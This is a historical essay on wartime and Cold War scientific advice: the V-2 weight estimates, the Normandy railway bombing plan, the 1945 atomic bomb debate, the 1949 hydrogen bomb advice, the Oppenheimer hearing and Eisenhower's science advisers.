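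The error grew in June, when photographs of Peenemünde, a research station on the Baltic, showed objects that looked about 38 feet long and 7 feet wide. A cylinder of that size has a volume of about 1,460 cubic feet and would hold about 65 tons of cordite if filled completely. Solid fuel also burns inside the casing that holds it, so the whole casing has to withstand the pressure. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, puts the steel casing at about 20 tons and the complete rocket at about 40.

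The real rocket, later known as the V-2, burned alcohol with liquid oxygen. Pumps forced the liquids into a separate combustion chamber, so the tanks did not have to withstand the pressure of burning. The rocket carried about four tons of alcohol, five tons of oxygen and a warhead of just under a ton. That left only about three of its nearly 13 tons for the tanks, the engine and everything else.

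| Date | Estimate by | Total weight | Warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1943 | War Office | 9½ tons | 1¼ tons |
| May 1943 | Sandys | 70 tons | up to 10 tons |
| 26 June 1943 | Jones | 40 to 80 tons | not given |
| 28 June 1943 | Sandys | 60 to 100 tons | 2 to 8 tons of explosive |
| July 1944 | Jones | not given | 3 to 7 tons |
| August 1944 | Jones | about 12 tons | about 1 ton |
| Actual rocket | | nearly 13 tons | just under 1 ton |

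The first estimate came close by luck. It described a 95-foot rocket, twice the real length, which the Germans would fire from a launcher about 100 yards long.

The larger figures frightened ministers. The Ministry of Home Security calculated that a ten-ton warhead might kill 600 people. One rocket an hour falling on London for a month might in theory kill 108,000.

On 29 June 1943 the two sides argued before the Defence Committee. Cherwell doubted that the Germans would put so much effort into such an unwieldy weapon. They had left the objects at Peenemünde in plain view, so he suspected a hoax to hide something else, possibly a pilotless aircraft. Sandys replied that it would be absurd to stage a hoax that would draw bombers to a valuable research station. Churchill asked Jones, who said that his evidence for the rocket was rather stronger than his evidence for the beams had been in 1940.

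Cherwell's argument depended on the rocket's estimated weight. A rocket of 60 tons or more would probably need a huge launcher, and nobody had definitely found one. He therefore doubted that the rocket existed, though the weight estimate could equally have been wrong. Jones had made the same mistake about weight in the report reproduced in The National Archives' *An extract from Air Scientific Intelligence Interim Report on German Long-range Rockets* (1943). But agents, prisoners and photographs all indicated that a rocket existed, and Jones trusted that evidence over a doubtful calculation.

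The committee agreed to bomb Peenemünde, which was worth attacking whatever the Germans were developing there, so it did not have to decide who was right about the rocket. It also told Sandys to continue and to look into pilotless aircraft with Jones's help. This was a sensible way to use Cherwell's objection, since the Germans were also developing a flying bomb, which reached London before the rocket did.

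Bomber Command sent 597 aircraft to Peenemünde on the night of 17 August and lost 40. The raid killed 735 people, including some senior technicians. The Germans then moved final assembly to an underground factory and most test launches to Poland. The raid probably delayed the rocket, but nobody can say by how much, because many rockets were also breaking up in flight.

Sandys recommended different actions for different sites, depending on how strong the evidence was. In *Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development* (1943), he advised bombing a large construction at Watten, in northern France, as soon as possible. Engineers could find no ordinary purpose for it, and they noticed that its buildings seemed designed to handle large quantities of liquid. The Germans did plan to make and store liquid oxygen there. Sandys thought the evidence about concrete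 platforms at nearby Wissant was too weak to justify an attack, and asked only for regular photographs.

That summer Isaac Lubbock, a fuel expert at an oil company, supplied the missing idea about fuel. He had seen American engineers pump liquid fuel into an engine, and within days of returning to Britain he sketched a liquid-fuelled rocket about the size of those in the photographs. Ten of the eleven members of an expert committee accepted that such a rocket could carry between one and five tons for 200 miles, but this showed only what was possible. The experts still thought a much heavier rocket might be coming. Because they insisted that it would need a mortar or a booster stage, intelligence staff spent a long time searching for mortars. In October Cherwell was still predicting that the rocket would prove "a mare's nest".

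Better evidence arrived in the summer of 1944. A test rocket crashed in Sweden on 13 June, and British officers found signs that it used liquid oxygen. Polish agents collected fragments from other tests, and the army captured documents in Normandy. ibiblio's *The Long-Range Rocket* recounts that Jones reported the rocket's correct weight on 10 August. Experts who had estimated a higher weight disputed his figure until engineers at Farnborough rebuilt the Swedish rocket.

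Jones later described British weapons experts as "spies on the laws of nature" for intelligence. They could say what physics allowed, but they tended to judge what the Germans had done by their own experience. He partly blamed this habit for the failure to discover German nerve gas, because Britain had left that question to its chemical warfare station instead of its intelligence staff.

Cherwell's mistake lasted far longer than Tizard's had in 1940, but Churchill still trusted him. In July 1944 Churchill ordered officials to keep Cherwell informed of all intelligence on the rocket.

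The inquiry's last forecast erred in the other direction, underestimating the threat. On 6 September the vice-chiefs of staff decided London no longer needed to expect rockets, because Allied armies were overrunning the launching areas in France and Belgium. An intelligence officer at the air defence headquarters objected that the rocket could still reach London from western Holland. Sandys nevertheless declared the Battle of London over on the evening of 7 September, according to *Lost In Space*, an article on the RAF's website. The next day a rocket fired from the outskirts of The Hague killed three people in Chiswick.

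### Railways or oil before Normandy

By early 1944 the Allies had to decide how heavy bombers could best help the Normandy landings, which were only months away. Solly Zuckerman, scientific adviser to the invasion's commanders, had surveyed bomb damage in Hull and Birmingham. He proposed attacking 79 railway centres in France and Belgium, especially their repair shops. He argued that if the Germans could not repair engines and track, smaller raids later would do lasting damage, and their reinforcements would reach Normandy slowly.

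Zuckerman based the plan on the campaigns in Sicily and Italy. He had used the same strategy "with some success" in the Mediterranean alongside the supreme commander, Dwight Eisenhower, and his deputy, Arthur Tedder (Dodd and Knapp, 2008, *How many Frenchmen did you kill?*). The plan therefore drew on experience of real bombing, unlike Cherwell's forecast about homeless Germans. But the three men who judged the strategy a success were also the plan's main supporters, and its success in the Mediterranean did not guarantee that it would work against a different railway network.

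Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American heavy bombers in Europe, wanted to attack German oil. Arthur Harris wanted to keep bombing German cities and said that his crews could not hit railway yards accurately enough. Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, authorised trial raids on yards at Trappes and Le Mans in early March, and their accuracy proved Harris wrong. The trials could not show that wrecking the yards would stop German troops, or that attacking oil would do less to stop them.

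On Saturday 25 March, Portal chaired a meeting with Eisenhower, Tedder, Harris, Spaatz and officials from several departments. Spaatz conceded that attacks on oil would have little immediate effect. An army can keep moving on fuel it has already stored. If German units in the west had three months' supply, for example, destroying every oil plant in April would not have halted their tanks until July, after the landings.

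The meeting chose the railways. According to the archive summary in the University of East Anglia's *Minutes of a meeting held on Saturday March 25th* (1944), it also promised to consider the oil plan seriously "after the first crisis of OVERLORD [the invasion] was passed". Spaatz lost the argument over what to bomb first, but he could raise the oil plan again. Two days later the British and American chiefs of staff agreed to put the heavy bombers under Eisenhower's control.

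Ministers then had to decide how many French deaths they could accept. Portal and Churchill's military secretary, Hastings Ismay, warned of 80,000 to 160,000 casualties, including 20,000 to 40,000 deaths. Churchill doubted that the military gain was worth "slaughtering" French civilians. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, feared lasting damage to relations with France.

The ministers argued through April and into May, but the raids had begun in March. By 26 April aircraft had hit 32 of the 79 targets. The head of the army, Alan Brooke, had opposed the plan but now backed it, because he did not want to change it six weeks before the landings. Planners also found that they had overestimated the weight of bombs needed, so they had overestimated the number of deaths too.

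Churchill proposed a ceiling of 10,000 deaths. Tedder agreed to attack only places where he expected no more than 100 deaths, which would have kept the total for all 79 targets below 8,000. On 2 May Eisenhower wrote to the War Cabinet that the success of the landings depended on the plan. Tedder, the plan's chief advocate, had drafted the letter. Churchill finally appealed to President Roosevelt, who backed Eisenhower.

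Some raids killed far more than 100 people. On 18 April alone, attacks on three railway centres killed about 1,500. Churchill kept asking Tedder for the latest death toll. Dodd and Knapp conclude that the final toll probably did not far exceed 10,000, and the deaths in one historian's accounts of individual raids add up to just under 11,000. The original forecast was therefore at least about double the actual toll. By late May the plan had cut the railways' capacity in northern France by almost half, and some German troops had to leave their trains as far away as Paris or even Metz.

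These results support Zuckerman's claim that bombing rail centres would slow the Germans, but they do not show that his plan was the best choice, because nobody can know what the same bombers would have achieved against oil. Attacks by smaller aircraft after the landings often achieved more for the resources used than the heavy raids had, which supports the critics who had wanted later, lighter attacks. Allied aircraft also stopped German troops from using Normandy's roads by day, so the railway raids only partly explain why German reinforcements struggled.

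The ruling also almost ended political debate about French deaths once Eisenhower's headquarters controlled the bombers, an effect ministers may not have expected. Heavy bombers killed about 2,000 residents of Caen in July and more than 1,500 people in Le Havre in September. Dodd and Knapp say such raids would once have needed the cabinet's approval.

### Choosing a way to decide

A decisive test that took little effort settled the beams dispute. A leader can use such a test when rival advisers predict different results, someone can run it before the deadline, and the effort is small compared with the harm of being wrong. It is best to agree beforehand what a failed test would mean. Many disputes cannot be settled this way. In 1942, for example, no quick trial could show whether Germans would give up if they lost their homes.

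Leaders can still use a test to settle part of a dispute. The trial raids in March 1944 resolved Harris's objection about accuracy, so the commanders could concentrate on whether railways or oil mattered more.

An inquiry that kept both explanations open suited the rocket dispute, because the evidence was incomplete and the attack was probably months away. A government can use this method when some action makes sense whichever side is right, as bombing Peenemünde did. The person in charge needs the power to demand evidence and should write down every assumption behind an estimate. If the War Office had written "assuming solid fuel" in April 1943, someone might have asked about liquid fuel sooner. An open inquiry is much less useful when the possible actions conflict. Ministers could not both evacuate London and leave everyone at home while they waited for better evidence.

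A ruling by the responsible commander suits a dispute like the one over whether to bomb railways or oil, where both sides want the same scarce resource and no test can compare their plans in time. The commander must have authority over the resource and answer for the result. Eisenhower met both conditions once he controlled the bombers, because he was also responsible for landing an army in June. The losing side may still have been right, and the commanders of 1944 allowed for this by promising to return to oil targets. Churchill's ceiling on deaths gave ministers a figure to hold Tedder to, but they set no similar limit for raids after the landings.

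## What happened to scientists who advised against using or building nuclear weapons?

Most scientists who opposed using or building nuclear weapons either kept their influence or had never had much. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, was an exception. In 1949 he advised against a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and in 1954 the US government revoked his security clearance. By contrast, Carl Spaatz, the American bomber commander, kept his command after losing the 1944 argument over whether to bomb railways or oil.

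### Bush's line to the president

Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer who headed a research institution in Washington, had the best access of any American scientist during the war. In June 1940 President Roosevelt's aide Harry Hopkins arranged a short meeting with the president, and Bush brought a one-page proposal for a committee to organise weapons research. Roosevelt approved it within minutes. In 1941 Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which later paid for Philip Morse's group of submarine analysts. Bush ran the office and reported directly to the president.

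The Tizard Committee had no money of its own, but Bush's office received funds from Congress and spent roughly half a billion dollars during the war, mostly on contracts with universities and companies. The office could therefore develop a device that no general or admiral had asked for, and show officers a working model instead of a proposal. It also managed the work on the atomic bomb until the army took over.

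Bush had less success with advice on policy. In September 1944 he and his deputy, the chemist James Conant, warned the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, that the United States and Britain could not keep the bomb to themselves for long. They wanted countries to exchange information and accept inspections. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) reports that some historians think the two men were trying to correct Roosevelt's belief that the monopoly would last. Roosevelt and Stimson maintained secrecy anyway (Galison and Bernstein, 1989, *In Any Light*).

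### The question put to scientists in 1945

In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic energy, with the approval of the new president, Harry Truman. Its members were senior officials, along with Bush, Conant and the physicist Karl Compton. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) quotes the committee's official task, which covered wartime controls, publicity, and postwar research and laws, but did not mention whether to use the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later said the committee's purpose was less to give advice than to show that the War Department had not decided alone.

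Four physicists served as the committee's scientific panel: Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Karl's brother Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago. When they met the committee on 31 May, Lawrence suggested demonstrating the bomb to the Japanese before using it on them. According to OSTI's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*, a US government history, others feared that the bomb might fail or that the Japanese might move prisoners of war to the site. The next day the committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning, against a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

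Arthur Compton recalled that the bomb's use had seemed "a foregone conclusion" from the start. IEER's *Always the Target* traces the choice of Japan to May 1943, when Bush and Conant attended a meeting of planners who already assumed Japanese forces were the likely target.

### The Franck Report

On 2 June Arthur Compton told his Chicago staff what the committee had concluded. Within nine days, seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a reply, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They claimed no authority on national policy, but felt obliged to speak because they knew of a grave danger that almost nobody else had heard of.

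The Franck Report argued against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan whether or not countries could agree to control nuclear weapons. If they could, a surprise attack might destroy the trust such an agreement needed. If they could not, an arms race would begin as soon as the United States revealed the bomb, so it should keep the bomb hidden while it built up a stockpile, which would take five or six years. The first argument favoured showing the bomb to the world instead, while the second favoured keeping it secret.

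Franck's group proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island to representatives of the United Nations, as the wartime alliance called itself. The United States could still use the bomb on Japan later if its allies and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. The group also thought other nations might need only three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb about four years later, in August 1949, when Los Alamos was still planning on a Soviet bomb in 1952.

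Arthur Compton sent the report to Stimson on 12 June with a note expressing doubts about it. He then helped judge it as a member of the panel, which answered on 16 June. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to military use, though they wanted the government to tell Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it. They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in political, social and military problems.

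Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016) point out in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* that the panel answered a different question from the one Franck's group raised. Franck's group wanted to show the bomb to allied nations to prepare for arms control, whereas the panel asked whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender.

Even that narrower question had no obvious answer. An explosion over Tokyo Bay at night would have faded to a tenth of its peak brightness within about eight seconds, so few officials would have seen it, and it would have left no lasting evidence. But a bomb dropped on forest within 50 kilometres of Tokyo would have flattened trees over an area 3 kilometres across. Von Hippel and Yoshida think this might have impressed Japan's leaders as much as the destruction of two distant cities.

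Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the panel's members also knew nothing about the military situation in Japan and that officials had told them an invasion was inevitable. They therefore compared the bomb with a bloody invasion, rather than with an offer to let Japan keep its emperor, which Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state, was urging Truman to make that same week.

The dissent reached Washington, but it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the Franck Report itself, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The Interim Committee reaffirmed its advice on 21 June, and Stimson's assistant did not send him a summary of the Chicago group's arguments until five days later. Stimson then had almost six weeks to act on them before Hiroshima. In late June Ralph Bard, a committee member from the navy department, broke with his colleagues and called for a preliminary warning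 to Japan. In July the Chicago physicist Leo Szilard organised a petition that about 68 scientists signed, but Truman never saw it.

The panel understood its task as commenting on the "initial use" of the bomb, wording that favored advice on how to use it over advice on whether to. But the wording probably did not decide the outcome by itself, because the panel was free to object and the committee had already rejected Lawrence's idea of a demonstration. Burr reports that historians disagree over whether Truman made a real decision or simply let earlier plans go ahead. If the panel had been asked a broader question, it might have compared the choices better, but the result would probably have been the same.

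### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei, while a hydrogen bomb fuses light ones. Hydrogen bomb fuel is cheap, so designers can add more to make a bigger explosion. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Conant had all supported research on the hydrogen bomb at some point. The Atomic Energy Commission was the civilian agency responsible for nuclear weapons. After the Soviet test of 1949, Lewis Strauss, one of its five members, called for a hydrogen bomb effort as large as the one that had produced the first atomic bomb.

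The commission asked its General Advisory Committee (GAC), nine scientists and engineers under Oppenheimer, questions that went well beyond physics, including whether the United States would use such a weapon if it had one, and whether one would be worth 2, 5 or 50 existing bombs. Eight members met in Washington at the end of October, and none supported a crash programme. Their report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) gave technical, military and moral reasons.

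The technical problem was getting an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, enough to fuse, probably with the help of tritium, a much scarcer form. Only a full test could show whether a design worked, and finding a good one might take many tests. Even so, the committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

On the military side, the committee doubted that a hydrogen bomb would destroy a given area more cheaply than atomic bombs. The area destroyed grows more slowly than the energy released, as its two-thirds power, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys only 100 times the area (1,000^⅔ = 100). In December one member, Lee DuBridge, took the calculation further:

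1. About 30 atomic bombs could destroy any realistic target as well as one hydrogen bomb could.
2. Making one hydrogen bomb would use material and reactor time that could otherwise produce eight atomic bombs.
3. The hydrogen bomb would therefore be nearly four times as efficient (30 ÷ 8 = 3.75). After allowing for other costs, DuBridge put the advantage at only two or three times.

The committee also thought the existing atomic bombs were enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union used a hydrogen bomb. It recommended making more material for atomic bombs and developing battlefield versions, so it was not against nuclear weapons in general.

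The members disagreed about how firmly to renounce the hydrogen bomb, so they attached two statements to the report. In the majority annex, Oppenheimer, Conant, DuBridge and three others warned that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide". They thought the United States should never build one, whatever the Soviet Union did, and hoped its example would help limit war. In the minority annex, Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the bomb "an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

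Galison and Bernstein find that neither group properly explained whether the United States would need a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union had one. They also find that the committee, which had supported slow work on the weapon since 1947, did not say why it had changed its mind.

Oppenheimer's view had shifted within days. On 21 October he wrote that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", and he later said Conant had changed his mind. The commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, thought the committee might have favoured the bomb if Conant had not opposed it so firmly. The eight signatures therefore carried less weight than eight independent judgements would have.

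### The case for building it

Edward Teller, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb since 1942, thought the American position would be "hopeless" if the Soviet Union got it first. Lawrence and his colleague Luis Alvarez told Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, that for the first time they feared losing a war. They had little direct evidence of a Soviet programme, but they pointed out that the Soviet Union had a leading expert on light elements. They also reasoned that it would struggle to compete in ordinary atomic bombs, and so might pursue the hydrogen bomb instead. The GAC could not show that they were wrong. John Manley, its secretary and a senior scientist at Los Alamos, admitted that Americans knew almost nothing about Soviet progress.

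Strauss told Truman that a "government of atheists" was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the bomb if the United States did not. They thought the bomb might deter war, and estimated that it would cost $100 million to $200 million to find out whether it would work.

McMahon disputed the moral argument against the hydrogen bomb. He calculated that 143 atomic bombs could destroy the same 1,000 square miles as one hydrogen bomb, so he saw no moral difference between them. This objection was serious because the committee wanted more atomic bombs. DuBridge replied that if the country was already in a bad moral position, it should try to improve it.

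### How Truman decided

The commission normally decided for itself whether to develop new weapons. This time it told Truman that it could not make the final decision, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. Its members had split three to two against the bomb.

Truman asked three officials to advise him. Lilienthal opposed the bomb and the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, supported it, so their advice depended on the secretary of state, Dean Acheson. Acheson met Oppenheimer privately but was not convinced. He asked an associate how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. Oppenheimer then gave up his plan to appeal to Truman in person. Three supporters of the bomb, Strauss, McMahon and Karl Compton, had each written to the president.

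The three officials met only twice. On 31 January 1950 they recommended going ahead at least as far as a test, and Lilienthal reluctantly agreed. Truman approved the recommendation in a seven-minute meeting and announced it the same day. He had already said that a paper from the Joint Chiefs "made a lot of sense". He had also barred government scientists and advisers from discussing the bomb publicly, so the GAC could not answer the senators who were pressing him to build it. Galison and Bernstein think his decision was virtually inevitable.

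The next day Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. In March Truman secretly ordered preparations to manufacture hydrogen bombs, although nobody yet knew how to make one work.

### A new design

The GAC's technical doubts soon proved sound. In 1950, calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam indicated that fusion in deuterium would die out, and estimates of the tritium needed rose sharply. The commission's new chairman, Gordon Dean, told Congress that one hydrogen bomb might cost as much as 100 or 150 atomic bombs. Around the end of the year, a panel under Oppenheimer concluded that the weapon was unlikely to be ready within five years.

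In March 1951 Teller and Ulam found a way round the problem. Earlier designs had relied on an atomic bomb to produce extreme heat. In the new design, the bomb's radiation would also compress the fuel. Denser fuel fuses faster, so more of it can react before the explosion blows it apart. Oppenheimer called the idea "technically sweet" and supported it. The United States tested a device the size of a house in November 1952. In March 1954 it exploded a bomb that an aircraft could carry, with the force of 15 million tons of TNT.

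The GAC's 1949 forecast of a better than even chance of building a hydrogen bomb within five years held up well, but the Oppenheimer panel's later forecast failed in less than two years. The new design removed most of the technical case against the bomb but did not affect the moral case. In 1952 a State Department panel that included Oppenheimer and Bush still proposed postponing the first test and seeking a ban on all such tests, but the proposal found no support in Washington.

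In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York, who had directed the second US weapons laboratory, judged the GAC's advice basically correct. The Soviet Union did not test a true hydrogen bomb until November 1955, 20 months after the American one, so a slower American programme might have been safe. But Soviet scientists were already working on the weapon before Truman decided. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness. His view undermines the majority's hope of setting an example, but not the case for a slower programme.

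### The Oppenheimer hearing

Several supporters of the hydrogen bomb blamed Oppenheimer for delaying it. In 1952 four chemists urged Truman not to reappoint him to the GAC. Teller told the FBI that he did not think Oppenheimer disloyal, but hoped he would lose all his defence posts. Truman let the terms of Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge expire that summer.

Strauss became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in July 1953. In November William Borden, a former aide to McMahon, accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet spy, and the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance the next month. Most of its charges concerned his past ties to Communists and his false statements about an approach from someone seeking information for the Soviet Union. But the commission also charged that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and kept obstructing it after Truman's decision.

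A three-man board heard the case against Oppenheimer in April and May 1954. Galison and Bernstein note that all eight hostile witnesses had supported the hydrogen bomb in 1949, though five other supporters of the bomb testified for him. Teller said he would rather see the country's vital interests in hands he understood better and therefore trusted more.

The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The commission upheld the decision four to one in June. The majority based its decision on his character and associations, not his advice on the bomb. Henry Smyth, a physicist who had voted against the hydrogen bomb in 1949, dissented.

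In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death. She found that the commission had broken its own rules and that the process had been biased and unfair. The FBI, for example, had listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers.

Oppenheimer showed little sign of the obstruction that the commission alleged. He did little to recruit scientists for the hydrogen bomb project, and the director of Los Alamos complained that he was merely "neutral". But he encouraged the physicist John Wheeler to set up a group at Princeton to work on the bomb, and he backed the Teller-Ulam design when it appeared. If the government no longer trusted his judgement, it could have stopped asking for his advice, as Truman had done in 1952.

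### Did the case silence later advisers?

Many scientists feared that the hearing would lead advisers to keep unwelcome opinions to themselves. Strauss had welcomed a similar effect in 1950, when he told the head of the FBI that the Fuchs case would make physicists "very careful of what they say publicly".

Aidinoff and Kaiser's *We've Been Here Before* describes Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing as a late example of anti-communist investigations that had long been routine. These investigations fell especially heavily on young nuclear physicists, whose lawyers often could not see the evidence. If fear silenced scientists, it probably began to do so before 1954, and mostly among people too junior to sit on important committees.

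However, scientists soon had more influence in the White House than before. Eisenhower turned to James Killian's panel in 1954 and created the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1957. Rabi, who called the hydrogen bomb evil and testified for Oppenheimer, had already succeeded him as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee. Opposing the hydrogen bomb did not generally end careers, though it may be why Conant did not become president of the National Academy of Sciences in 1950.

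Scientists also faced consequences for speaking against Oppenheimer. Many physicists shunned Teller after he testified. Lawrence was ill and did not testify, but he also feared offending Oppenheimer's supporters. These careers do not show how many advisers softened their advice or refused to serve, because nobody recorded the warnings that scientists decided not to give.

### How far an adviser's job extends

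Strauss complained in 1951 that scientists who had first opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral grounds were now raising technical objections. He compared relying on them to giving a campaign to a commander who did not want to fight. His concern was reasonable, because a president cannot check the physics, and an adviser who thinks a weapon is evil may be too quick to believe it will not work.

The GAC had guarded against this in 1949 by describing the technical problems in one part of its report and attaching its members' recommendations separately. It also gave odds of success that helped its opponents. Oppenheimer's 1950 panel made the forecast that turned out wrong, but its members included Alvarez and three generals who usually supported the hydrogen bomb. Alvarez later said that he had not understood the report and that Oppenheimer had duped him.

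Scientists who supported the bomb also took positions on questions outside physics. In March 1950, after months of campaigning for the hydrogen bomb, Teller wrote that it was not a scientist's job to decide whether to build it. The 1945 panel endorsed military use of the atomic bomb in the same short document in which it said it had no special competence in military problems. As Primack and von Hippel argued, advisers who claim to stick to technical matters can still be making policy.

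Advisers stay within their remit when they answer a policy question from the decision-maker, as the GAC did when the commission asked about the military value of the hydrogen bomb. Uninvited advice is harder to justify when outsiders know the facts and can argue for themselves. In 1945 secrecy prevented that, so Franck's group had a strong reason to speak. Advisers do exceed their remit if they bend a technical estimate to suit their policy views or secretly obstruct a decision the government has made.

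### The five questions

Bush had direct access to Roosevelt and enough money to test ideas for new weapons. The groups that advised on whether to use or build nuclear weapons had much less access and money.

| Question | Scientific panel, 1945 | Franck's group, 1945 | GAC, 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access? | To Stimson's committee, but not to Truman. | No. Arthur Compton forwarded its report with his own doubts. | To the commission. Oppenheimer saw Acheson but gave up on seeing Truman. |
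| Data access? | Excellent on the bomb, poor on Japan. | Good on the physics, poor on Japan. | Excellent on the bomb, very poor on Soviet progress. |
| A sponsor with power to act? | Stimson, who wanted advice on using the bomb. | None. | Lilienthal, who could not win over Truman or Acheson. |
| Quick tests against results? | For the bomb, in July, but not for how Japan would react to a demonstration. | None for its forecast of an arms race. | None. Only a full test could settle whether the bomb would work. |
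| An independent check? | Franck's group disagreed, but the panel itself judged the objections. | The panel reviewed its proposal, but Arthur Compton sat on the panel. | Teller, Lawrence and the Joint Chiefs disputed its advice, but no neutral group compared the two cases. |

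## Why did American presidents' science advisers gain influence after 1954 and lose it by 1973?

In the spring of 1954, as Oppenheimer's security hearing approached, President Eisenhower asked a different group of scientists for help. He feared a surprise attack by Soviet bombers and was dissatisfied with what his intelligence agencies could tell him about them. Over the next six years he took scientists' advice on missiles, spy planes, space and nuclear testing, sometimes against the wishes of his own departments. In 1973 Richard Nixon abolished the committee that had supplied much of it. The scientists had no power beyond what a president gave them, and later presidents wanted this kind of advice less than Eisenhower had.

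### Killian's panel

Truman created the Science Advisory Committee in 1951 but hardly used it. Trevor Gardner, who handled research for the secretary of the Air Force, read a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, warning that a surprise attack might destroy 85 per cent of America's strategic bombers. He complained to Lee DuBridge, a former member of the GAC, that DuBridge's Science Advisory Committee was neglecting the danger. Its members met Eisenhower on 27 March 1954, and in July he authorised one of them, James Killian, to lead a study. Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was an administrator rather than a scientist or engineer.

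He recruited 42 experts and divided them into groups on attack, defence and intelligence, with a smaller group on communications. The CIA's history of the U-2 spy plane records that they held 307 meetings in 20 weeks. According to MIT's account, they had unrestricted access to every national defence project and plan. Their report reached Eisenhower on 14 February 1955.

According to the report's timetable, the United States could strike harder than the Soviet Union in 1955 but was too vulnerable to surprise attack. Its position would improve for a few years and then worsen, until an attack by either side would destroy both. The panel wanted new technology to delay that last period for as long as possible.

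The intelligence group produced the quickest result. Edwin Land, the inventor of the instant camera, led it and liked committees small enough to fit into a taxi. The group questioned the generals and admirals in charge of intelligence, who could not answer its questions. The best photographs of the Soviet interior were still German ones from the Second World War, and covered only the area west of the Urals.

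A CIA official showed Land a drawing of a light aircraft that Kelly Johnson, a designer at Lockheed, had offered to the Air Force, which had turned it down. Allen Donovan, an aeronautical engineer on an Air Force advisory panel, thought a spy plane would be safe from Soviet fighters only above 70,000 feet, where the air is so thin that a jet engine gives about 6 per cent of its sea-level thrust. An engine that produced 10,000 pounds of thrust on the ground would produce about 600 pounds at that height. Johnson's aircraft weighed 15,000 pounds, so to stay level with that engine, its wings would have to supply 25 pounds of lift for every pound of drag (15,000 ÷ 600). Long, thin glider wings can do that. Military rules required aircraft strong enough for sharp turns at high speed, and the extra weight would have kept the aircraft too low.

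Land's group wanted the CIA to run the flights, because armed military aircraft over the Soviet Union might start a war. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, preferred agents to machines and opposed the project. Early in November 1954 Land and Killian went over his head to Eisenhower, who asked many hard questions and approved the aircraft. They then persuaded Dulles. Land's group had not thought of the aircraft, and Donovan had already made the technical case for it. But Donovan's panel reported to the Air Force, which had rejected the design, while Land could take the same case to the president.

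The government acted more slowly on the panel's advice about missiles. The panel wanted the National Security Council to recognise the Air Force's intercontinental missile as "a nationally supported effort of highest priority", as quoted by the Air Force Historical Foundation, and also wanted a missile with a range of 1,500 miles. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 257th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records that in August the Council was still waiting for a proposal on the intercontinental missile. The Defense Department had five plans for the shorter-range one and until December to report on them. Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, complained that he already had too many new projects. Eisenhower wanted a few missiles as a deterrent, but not a thousand, because he would never fight that kind of war. The intercontinental missile got top priority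 in September, seven months after the panel reported.

On early warning, the Council asked officials to trace how news of an attack would reach the people who had to act on it, to organise tests, and to provide a briefing on how exposed the bombers were. It did not adopt the panel's idea of an office to reroute urgent messages, and Eisenhower complained that every new need produced a proposal for a new department. Work on the Arctic radar line had begun separately. In a 1986 American Archive of Public Broadcasting interview, Killian said that inaccurate reports of a large Soviet bomber fleet had helped bring it about.

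### Sputnik and the move to the White House

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Eleven days later Eisenhower met the Science Advisory Committee. Its chairman was now Isidor Rabi, a friend from Eisenhower's time as president of Columbia University. Rabi said that many policy questions reaching a president had a strong scientific component, and urged Eisenhower to appoint a science adviser. Killian added that the adviser would need a committee. *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (Rigden, 2007) quotes the physicist Hans Bethe, who remembered that Eisenhower grasped the point at once and told an aide to see that it was done.

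In November Eisenhower made Killian his special assistant for science and technology and moved the committee into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). The committee had previously reported to the Office of Defense Mobilization, with several layers of officials between it and the president, but Killian now met Eisenhower almost daily.

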